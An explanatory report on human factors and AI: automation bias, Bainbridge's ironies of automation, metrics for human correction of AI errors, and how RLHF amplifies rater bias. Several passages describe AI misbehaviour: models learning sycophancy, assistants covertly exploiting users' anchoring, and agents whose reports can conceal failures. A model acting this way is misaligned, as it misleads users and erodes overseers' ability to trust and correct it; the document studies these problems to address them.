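# How human-factors researchers and AI developers can work together on systems that resist human biases

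## Human factors, human biases and how AI models are made

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when using technology, and of how to design technology to suit them. Its researchers have spent decades studying the errors that pilots, nurses and plant operators make when working with machines. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now encounter many of the same errors, because people grade an AI model's answers during training, decide whether to believe its answers once it is in use, and are responsible for stepping in when it goes wrong.

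Many of the mistakes people make in these jobs are predictable. A human bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of correctness, rather than random error or a difference in values. A nurse who reads a dial sometimes too high and sometimes too low makes random errors. Two nurses who disagree about how much risk a painkiller is worth may both have read the dial correctly but differ in values. A nurse whose readings always drift toward the figure on a nearby monitor has a bias. Of the three, only the bias has a direction that a designer can predict and try to counter.

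### What human-factors researchers do

The field of human factors grew out of military aviation. Design flaws in Second World War aircraft, including one in an escape hatch, led to thousands of casualties, and after the war aviation psychologists founded the Human Factors Society in the United States. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E* gathers descriptions of the field from various agencies. The Transportation Research Board's description best captures the field's working attitude, which is that engineers can design the road and the car, but not the driver. Researchers therefore measure what drivers can see and do, and these measurements determine the lettering and spacing of signs and the timing of signals. Human-factors researchers treat a bias the same way, as a property of the operator that the equipment, the task and the training have to allow for.

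Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field closest to human factors. InformIT's *The Evolution of Human-Computer Interaction* defines it as the study and practice of usability, meaning software that people will want to use, can use and find effective. The word "want" distinguishes HCI from human factors. Pilots do not choose their cockpits, but the office workers and hobbyists whom HCI researchers began to study in the 1980s could give up on a program they disliked. The Human Factors Society co-sponsored the first large HCI conference in 1983 and then withdrew, and the two groups went on to publish in different places. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on what AI designers can learn from aviation, describes human factors as having developed separately, with a focus on industrial plants, aircraft and other systems where mistakes can kill people.

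User-experience design has a different focus. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the international standard for human-centred design, defines user experience as a person's perceptions and responses that come from using a product or expecting to use it. The professions overlap, and under the standard, designers should apply human-factors knowledge. But users can have an excellent experience with a chatbot while failing to notice its mistakes, and a human-factors researcher would want to measure that failure.

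Human-systems integration is a management and engineering process that brings human considerations into every stage of a system from concept to operation. It covers staffing, training and safety as well as the design of displays and controls. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), practitioners agree that the work should start from the context of use: the users, tasks, surroundings and range of situations in which a system will operate. AI developers seldom work this way, and the same volume gives an example of what can go wrong. A deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, matched human specialists under controlled conditions. But it proved unusable in real clinics in Thailand because of factors in the surroundings that became apparent only in the field.

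### How judgment goes wrong around machines

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or the absence of output, despite available evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots of highly automated aircraft and described the machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Pilots rely on the message on the display instead of looking at the instruments. A person may then act on a wrong message (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because no message came (an error of omission).

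Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an error of commission by pilots in simulated flights. Before flying, the pilots were reminded that five other indicators of engine fire were available to them. Yet nearly all of them shut down an engine when the cockpit's alerting system showed a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. People's accounts of how they rely on a machine are therefore poor evidence of what they will do, which should worry developers who study reliance through user surveys.

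In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often this happens in a controlled experiment. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

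Yet the students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They were undergraduates doing a simple task, so the exact figures will not carry over to a cockpit or a hospital. The pattern still matters because taking the aid away would have removed the bias but also lowered the score.

Complacency is slack monitoring of a machine that usually works. It overlaps with automation bias, which concerns what a person accepts from the machine rather than how closely they watch it, and some researchers would merge the two. In studies cited in Communications of the ACM, for example, drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead, became less aware of hazards and took longer to respond to them.

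The complacent driver loses situation awareness, which is the perception and understanding of whatever in the surroundings matters to the task. It is a state of knowledge rather than a bias, though biases can destroy it. In 1985 a Boeing 747 flying as China Airlines Flight 006 lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet toward the ocean.

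People show anchoring and confirmation bias even without AI. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer or number one has seen. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. An AI system's answer can have the same effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people agree with a system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

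Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated it in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and letting them propose other triples to work out what it was. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two, proposed triples that matched this guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and announced the wrong rule after hearing that each triple was correct. The actual rule was any three rising numbers. They could have discovered their mistake by proposing 1, 2, 3, but that meant trying a triple they expected to fail. Someone who asks a chatbot only for reasons why a hunch is right similarly fails to look for evidence against it.

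### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why automation causes such trouble. It discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate and may have given little thought to as a job. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

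People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

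A more serious problem than boredom is that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task.

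Taking over from an automated system requires skills that automation erodes. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose their sense of timing, and even a former expert may make the plant oscillate around its target value. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and newcomers may never acquire it, because people learn it by acting and seeing the result. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary shift. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned while running it by hand, but later generations cannot. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may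 therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. When an automatic system fails, the failure should be obvious. Where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Such remedies can also backfire. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's term "irony", meaning a solution that makes the problem bigger, to their own profession's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

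Bainbridge built her argument on other people's studies, and not every step transfers to AI. The half-hour limit on attention applies to screens where almost nothing happens, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answers has plenty to look at. Her points that people lose skills and cannot check a faster machine in real time do not depend on an empty screen. She also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which is somewhat encouraging for designers who can give them that time.

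### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that produces text, and developers build it in stages. In pre-training, they have it predict each next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and they adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and many human misconceptions this way. It does not yet work well as an assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

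Post-training uses human or AI judgments to shape how the model behaves, so that it answers requests. Developers typically begin with examples of good replies, then collect comparisons between replies. A rater, a person whose judgments of model outputs help train or evaluate a model, reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Further training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. Another AI model can also choose between replies, following instructions that people wrote. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace these judgments with an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code runs.

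Developers evaluate the model during and after training. They use tests with known answers, further comparisons by raters, and specialists who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They then release the model in a product with an interface, standing instructions and permission to do certain things. When they later update the model, they may draw on users' conversations and their positive or negative ratings.

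Human judgment enters this cycle through raters, users and overseers. Raters judge a model's replies during post-training and evaluation. Their biases do the widest damage, because if they prefer replies that sound assured or agree with them, the model learns to give such replies to everybody. After release, users decide whether to act on each answer. A user's bias mostly harms that one decision, although it can also affect the model through feedback. Overseers are responsible for checking an AI system's outputs or actions and stepping in when they are wrong, such as a doctor who must confirm a machine's reading of a scan. Mitchell and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard and expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that people can stay alert on demand.

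### What agents change

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing tools and acting on files, accounts or websites without a person directing each action. A chatbot's user can read one answer and decide what to do with it, but Mitchell and colleagues describe agents as producing plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Some of these actions, such as deleting files or making private data public, are hard or impossible to undo, so checking only the final output may catch a mistake too late.

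Many agents also give the user the role of overseer by stopping to ask permission before they act. These requests can come so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts with coding agents. They assume that the agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

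Unlike these programmers, Bainbridge's operators could check a process against a known target. Engineers knew how the temperature in a batch process should rise and fall, so a display could show the target beside the actual value. Nobody can specify the expected course in this way for an agent that is meant to work out the steps itself. The agent's own account is a weak substitute, because its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and its reports can conceal failures.

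Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and they call the evidence that Bainbridge's irony extends to agents "emerging". They also warn of a potential feedback loop between oversight and training. Developers can use people's interactions with an agent to train it further, and an approval that the user gave without reading may then count in favour of whatever the agent did.

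## What resisting human biases means and how it can be measured

When developers claim that an AI system resists human biases, they could mean that the model did not learn its raters' biases, that it does not exploit or amplify its user's biases, or that the person and the system together reach the right result even when the person is biased. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so nobody can test the claim until the developers specify which one they mean.

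### Three meanings of "resist"

Suppose a programmer believes that a website is slow because of its database, when the real cause is an oversized image. The programmer mentions this hunch to an AI model, which agrees. This tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and the model may have learned it from its raters' judgments during post-training. Developers can test for it without recruiting users by asking the model the same question with and without the hunch and checking both answers against the known cause. Running the test before and after post-training shows whether the raters' judgments made the model more sycophantic.

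A model can also amplify a user's bias without having learned one from raters. If the programmer asks only for reasons why a database might be slow, a list of true reasons answers the question but makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Exploiting a bias means profiting from it, as when a shopping assistant quotes an inflated price first so that the next one looks cheap. To detect amplification or exploitation, researchers have to study users as well as the model's answers, for example by recording what users believe before and after a conversation.

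Even if the model agrees too readily, the programmer and the system may find the oversized image together, for example if the software times each part of the page and shows the results before anybody changes the database. Conversely, a very accurate model still does damage with its rare mistakes if programmers approve everything it proposes. Researchers therefore have to test a person, a model and an interface together on a task to learn whether they reach the right result. Experiments on automation bias do this, and most of the measures below apply to the combination.

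### Fairness, training and automation

In public debate, "AI bias" usually means unfair treatment of social groups. Von Felten's *Beyond Isolation* (2025) defines it more broadly as any systematic deviation of an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some norm. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* also counts using a system in conditions its training did not cover as bias, even when no social groups are involved.

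A system can be fair without resisting human bias. Doctors have historically underdiagnosed heart disease in women, and a model trained on their records can repeat the pattern. A hospital could correct the model so that it missed the disease equally often in women and men, but its doctors might still accept every miss, whether the patient was a woman or a man. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's wrong outputs, and comparing the model's results between groups does not measure it.

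A system that resists bias has to work with people as they are, so building one is different from training people out of their biases. Instruction does not always change what people do. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) describes a test-track study by Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo Cars. Alerts kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet almost 30% of the drivers let the car crash into an object. They said afterwards that they had seen it coming but trusted the car to deal with it. Ljung Aust added that some people still trust the car even when the manual explains, with pictures, which objects it cannot detect. The drivers were Volvo employees, who may trust a Volvo more than most people do, so the 30% cannot be taken as a figure for drivers in general.

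A company can also eliminate a user's bias by eliminating the user's role, and sometimes it should. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) asks whether a system that far outperforms people should operate alone, because a person who trusts it blindly provides no meaningful oversight. But nobody would then correct the system's remaining errors, and any biases it learned from its raters would persist. Developers should call this arrangement automation and judge it by the system's own error rate.

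### How human and AI biases compound

The National Academies describe a chain in which people's choices about data and algorithms bias the AI system, and the system's errors then bias the decisions of the people who use it. Mistakes can enter as early as data labeling. One study they cite found that an average of 3.4% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets.

A person who checks a system's output is supposed to catch its errors, which works best if the two judge independently. Suppose a system misses 10% of faults and an inspector misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only 2% of the time. If the inspector looks only where the system points, the pair will miss at least 10%. According to the National Academies, people tend to work in this serial way. They anchor on the system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree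 with it. When the system is wrong, they are 30–60% more likely to make an error than people who received no advice. In one experiment, air traffic controllers performed better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. These studies date from 1994 to 2005 and used much older technology, but the same arithmetic applies to any system.

Human and AI biases can also diminish each other, and von Felten's term "compound human-AI bias" covers this as well as biases that grow. Von Felten summarises an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which people made more biased judgments after using an image generator that over-represented white men as financial managers. Accurate AI recommendations, by contrast, improved people's judgment. Researchers who score only the decisions people make with the AI would miss such effects, because the changed judgment can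 last beyond the session.

Leading questions may also reinforce a user's bias. When von Felten asked ChatGPT to confirm that the political right was destroying democracy, it listed actions that critics object to. When asked the same question about the left, it asked for more detail. A user inclined to believe the worst of the right could take the first reply as confirmation and skim over the counterarguments that followed. Because there was only one reply to each question, the example illustrates a possible mechanism but does not show that the model has a consistent slant.

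### Hard cases

A bias exists only relative to a stated standard, and observers can pick the wrong one. Suppose a user with two debts asks for a plan to repay the smaller one first, although the larger one carries more interest. This is a mistake if the standard is total interest paid, but the user may value having one creditor fewer, or know from experience that early success will keep them going. A sensible system would state the extra cost and then write the plan. The request was an error if the user had overlooked the interest and now changes course. A user who still wants the same plan was expressing a preference, and a system that kept arguing would not be resisting any bias. Bias research has also had trouble choosing a standard. The National Academies note that it has usually compared people with an ideal of maximising expected utility, which critics have disputed since the 1950s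 as a description of how people decide.

Experts' hunches are sometimes right when they contradict the system. Fok gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers know this limit and override the camera there. It would be confirmation bias if they kept their own setting after test shots with it came out badly. Many experts cannot explain their hunches so clearly, and then the best evidence is a record of past disagreements with the system, because a single successful override could have been luck. If a radiologist has been right in most of the cases where she overruled the software, her hunches contain information that the software lacks, and a design that leads her to abandon them does harm.

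A system that overrides its user "for their own good" might score very well on final results, but it has taken the decision away from the person, which makes it automation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews approaches to appropriate reliance, and in all of them the person stays in control and makes the final decision. Covert steering is harder to classify. A budgeting assistant could show a high savings target first so that the user anchors on it and saves more. This exploits a bias, so the assistant fails on that count even if the user ends up richer. Asking a programmer to confirm the deletion of a database is different, because the programmer can see the obstacle and can still go ahead.

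The most confusing case is a person who is right 70% of the time and follows a system that is right 90% of the time. If nothing in a particular case indicates which of them is wrong, the person does best by always following the system, and will then be wrong 10% of the time. Anyone who examined only those failures would see a person repeatedly accepting wrong answers, but this is automation bias only if evidence of the particular error was available. "Available" has to mean that this user could have found the evidence in the time allowed and recognised what it meant. The Volvo drivers saw the object in front of them, and Skitka's students had instruments they knew were always right. A patient who receives a plausible but wrong answer about a rare disease may have no such evidence.

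Fok makes the same point by distinguishing two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what they could know. Suppose a system gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. If a person who is right 60% of the time defers when unsure to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, deferring is the right policy even when the system turns out to be wrong.

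Claims about complacency also need a standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies one for a flight simulation by calculating how often an operator should check each task and what is lost by departing from that pattern. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people whose automation was constantly reliable monitored less efficiently. Without such a calculation, calling an operator complacent does little more than assign blame. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who objected in 2000 that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

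Outcomes are still useful for scoring a system. Over many cases, developers want people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance here. But not every departure from that ideal is evidence that the person was biased.

### Measuring corrections

In 2022 the National Academies still listed methods for measuring bias in human-AI teams among the field's research needs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI judgment on safety tasks and provides a useful set of measures. Let A = 1 when the AI is right about a case and A = 0 when it is wrong, and define H the same way for the person. A vertical bar in a formula means "given that".

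- The correction rate, Pr(H=1 | A=0), is the share of the AI's errors on which the person gives the right answer.
- Accuracy when the AI is right, Pr(H=1 | A=1), is the share of the AI's right answers on which the person is also right.
- Opportunity, Pr(H=1, A=0), is the share of all cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong.
- Risk, Pr(H=0, A=1), is the share of all cases in which the person is wrong and the AI is right.

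Opportunity is the correction rate multiplied by the AI's error rate, so it shrinks as the AI improves, even if people stay equally good at spotting its errors.

An invented example shows why developers need to measure more than overall accuracy. The AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. A person judges the same cases unaided and later judges equivalent ones with the AI's answers on the screen.

| Measure | Unaided | Aided |
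|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 66 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Right when the AI is right | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Correction rate | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Opportunity | 10% | 4% |
| Risk | 24% | 8% |

The developer could truthfully advertise that the AI raised this person's accuracy by ten points. Over the same cases, though, the person's corrections fell from 10 when unaided to 4 with the AI. An employer who kept the person as a safeguard would get a slightly worse result than the 80 the AI would have scored alone.

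The ten-point gain also depends on how often the AI is right. The person gained 20 percentage points on cases the AI got right and lost 30 on cases it got wrong. With the AI right 80% of the time, the net effect is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. If cases were harder after release and the AI was right only 60% of the time, the same behaviour would produce no gain (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0). Below 60%, the person would do worse with the AI than without it. A developer who tests a system on easy cases can therefore report a benefit that users don't get.

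Some errors also do more harm than others. The AI helped this person get 16 more answers right, but led them to miss six corrections they would otherwise have made. If failing to correct an AI error does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, for example because it leads to an overdose, the assistance does more harm than good despite the higher score.

Opportunity and risk also limit what any combination of the person and the AI could achieve. A perfect referee, who picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it, would score 80 + 10 = 90 with the unaided person. The gain over the better of the two alone always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is 10 points. With the aided person, the maximum score drops to 84 because the person now repeats so many of the AI's errors.

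Shi and colleagues measure this overlap as excess joint error, which is how often the person and the AI are both wrong, minus how often they would both be wrong if their errors were unrelated. Unaided, the person is wrong in 34% of cases and the AI in 20%, so the expected rate of joint error is 6.8%. The actual rate is 10%, an excess of 3.2 percentage points. When the person is aided, the expected rate is 4.8% and the actual rate is 16%, an excess of 11.2 points. The aided person makes fewer errors, but more of those errors are ones the AI also makes.

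Careless data handling can distort all these figures. If researchers treat the majority vote of several people as the human answer, a condition with more voters will look more accurate for that reason alone. Shi and colleagues found this problem in their own data and removed the extra answers.

### Measuring reliance

Many researchers use simpler measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. If each case in the example has only two possible answers, agreement rises from 66% unaided to 88% aided, which a developer might present as growing confidence and a critic as growing automation bias. Trust questionnaires have a different weakness because they measure an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust.

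Reducing reliance is no better as a goal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that disagreement lowers people's reliance whether or not the AI is correct. A design that makes people suspicious of everything may raise the correction rate but lower their accuracy when the AI is right, so developers should report the two together.

Researchers learn more if people answer first, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments and found three ways of classifying these patterns. In ten experiments, researchers compared only the advice with the final answer, and counted accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This method gives people credit for relying on the AI even when they would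 have answered correctly anyway. In two other experiments, researchers assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

The other ten used a pair of measures that look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person started wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
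- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person started right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the person in the example starts with the unaided answers and reconsiders only when the AI disagrees. The AI is right in 24 of these disagreements, and the person switches in 16, so RAIR is 16/24, or 0.67. The person is right in the other 10 and keeps their answer in four, so RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. A perfect score on each is 1. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that the framework behind these measures recognises appropriate reliance only if the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. This pair does not meet that condition, because it scores 76 and the AI alone scores 80.

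Asking people for a first answer makes them think before they see the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing and may itself reduce anchoring. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this procedure, so their results may understate automation bias in products that display the AI's answer immediately. For such products, comparing two separate groups, one with the AI and one without, is safer.

The person in the example followed the AI in 22 of 34 disagreements. Following it every time would have raised their score from 76 to 80, which suggests they relied on it too little. But in six cases they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which looks like relying on it too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this contradiction in published research and resolved it by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose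 when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. If the evidence in each case were good enough to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker would score 90, failing only where the person and the AI are both wrong. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly 22 times, as the person did, would score 88. The person therefore lost two points (90 − 88) by following the AI slightly too seldom and twelve (88 − 76) by following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that cooperation could add to the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Here that is 10 points, which gives 0.2 and 1.2. In practice the evidence is rarely so complete, and the ideal score would lie between 80 and 90.

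The two losses may need different remedies. People who misjudge the AI's accuracy might do better if they were told what it is. That would not help people who know the AI's accuracy but do not examine the case itself. They might need cognitive forcing, better incentives or a clearer display. Most of the loss in the example comes from poor discrimination, so raising or lowering people's trust in the AI would not fix the main problem.

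No measure of reliance can replace measuring the final accuracy of the person and AI together. Fok imagines two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise exactly when it is right. Both accept its right answers and otherwise work alone. They both rely on it almost perfectly, yet Avery ends up with 82% accuracy and Blake with 55%.

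These measures all describe one period of use, but Bainbridge's argument about fading skills concerns years. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their score by the time elapsed. If the person in the example scored 66 unaided in January and 60 in July, this drift would be −1 point a month. Di Santi and Florida combine drift with a second measure, the percentage by which the joint score exceeds the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores. In the example, this is (76 − 80)/80, or −5%. They have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, but any employer could easily run a test with the AI switched off.

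### Turning the claim into a requirement

"Resists automation bias" is not yet something that a tester can pass or fail. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends testing safety-critical systems with representative users in realistic conditions. Operators should demonstrate that they can detect the AI's failures in time, even when they are distracted or their vigilance is low. A developer could apply this to an invented system that recommends drug doses to hospital pharmacists:

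Forty hospital pharmacists who had no part in developing the system each review 60 dose recommendations in a simulation. They have the patient's chart open and work at their normal pace, with normal interruptions. Five of the recommendations contain a planted error that contradicts a value in the chart. Together, the pharmacists must give the right dose for at least 173 of the 200 planted errors and for at least 95% of the 2,200 correct recommendations.

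The requirement specifies pharmacists because students or online workers might behave differently. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise. The 95% condition prevents the developer from meeting the requirement by making pharmacists doubt everything.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes the system has made. They should be rare, since people who expect an error on every other screen will look harder than they would at work. Some should come late in the session, when attention has dropped. Using about 100 different errors, each shown to two pharmacists, keeps a few unusually easy ones from deciding the result. Before the test, a separate group of pharmacists should work through the same cases without recommendations. If they give the right dose nearly every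 time, the evidence was available, and failures in the main test suggest that the system influenced the pharmacists. Otherwise, the test measures the difficulty of the cases.

Suppose the hospital wants to be confident that the true correction rate is above 80%. If judgments were independent, about 110 planted errors would be enough for a system with a true rate of 90% to pass nine times in ten, and for one with a rate of only 80% to pass one time in twenty. But a careful pharmacist tends to be careful on all five errors, so five judgments from one person contain less information than five from different people. If the correlation between them is 0.2, which a pilot study would have to check, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to just under 200. To allow for chance, the pass mark is then 173 of 200, or 86.5%.

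Passing the test would support a claim only about these users, this task and these kinds of error. It could also count as evidence toward a human readiness level, a rating of how ready a system is for its users. When the developer updates the model, the hospital should repeat the test with errors from the new version, because pharmacists may have learned to spot the old ones.

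## Human bias in the judgments used to train models

Unlike the pharmacists in that test, who would be judging a finished system, raters make their judgments during post-training, when their biases can become part of the model's behaviour. Training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong one in the model.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating raters' choices between replies as ground truth, as one would treat the answers in a mathematics dataset. Raters follow instructions and work under time pressure, and they may prefer a confident reply even when it is wrong.

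Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives every reply a score called its reward. Raters never state such scores, so developers have to infer them. They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that relates the rewards of two replies, a and b, to the chance that a rater prefers a:

Pr(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the two rewards, and exp(x) means e to the power x. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share p of raters prefers a, the fitted gap is

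r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a user mentions a mistaken belief, and 55% of raters prefer a wrong answer that agrees with it to a correct one. The wrong answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Raters who click at random pull p toward 50%, which shrinks the gap but cannot reverse it. For p to pass 50% in favour of a wrong answer, many raters have to make the same mistake. A human-factors researcher could find out why they do, for example by showing some raters the same two answers with the user's belief deleted from the prompt. If only 30% of them chose the wrong answer, the stated belief must have swayed the raters who saw it. If the figure stayed at 55%, the raters probably did not know the right answer and would need better reference material.

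### From a reward to behaviour

Developers next train the language model to produce replies that earn high rewards. They also penalise it for drifting from the model they started with, partly because a reward model can badly overrate unusual replies. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − λ × drift

where λ is the penalty weight. The drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If there are only two possible replies, and the chance of the wrong one is s before training and t afterwards, the drift is t ln(t/s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)). Setting the derivative of the whole expression with respect to t to zero gives the optimum:

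t / (1 − t) = s / (1 − s) × exp(reward gap / λ)

By the same reasoning, when there are more replies, each reply's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward / λ), rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(2.0), or about 7.4. A model that began at even odds then gives the wrong answer about 88% of the time, although raters preferred that answer only 55% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the model would have matched the raters. The table shows other cases with a weight of 0.1.

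| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Reward gap | Wrong answers after training, from 50% | Wrong answers after training, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 77% | 15% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 28% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | 75% |

Training also amplifies good judgment. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give the right or wrong answer. If better working conditions reduced how often raters prefer the wrong answer from 55% to 45%, the trained model would be wrong 12% of the time instead of 88%. This is the best argument for spending money on modest improvements in ratings. A model that already gives the right answer 95% of the time is less vulnerable to rater bias, though not safe from it.

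The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the prompt has only two possible replies. The weight of 0.1 is illustrative. Real reward models learn from limited data and generalise from one prompt to another, so they may remove a bias or spread it to prompts that no rater saw.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more general results about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure just described, under similar idealised assumptions. When the penalty is strong, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the penalty is weak, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if correcting replies earn more on average.

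They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic where rewards favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. The direction of the effect therefore holds outside the idealised mathematics, although rewards favoured the truth on most questions in this test.

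### How well people judge AI answers

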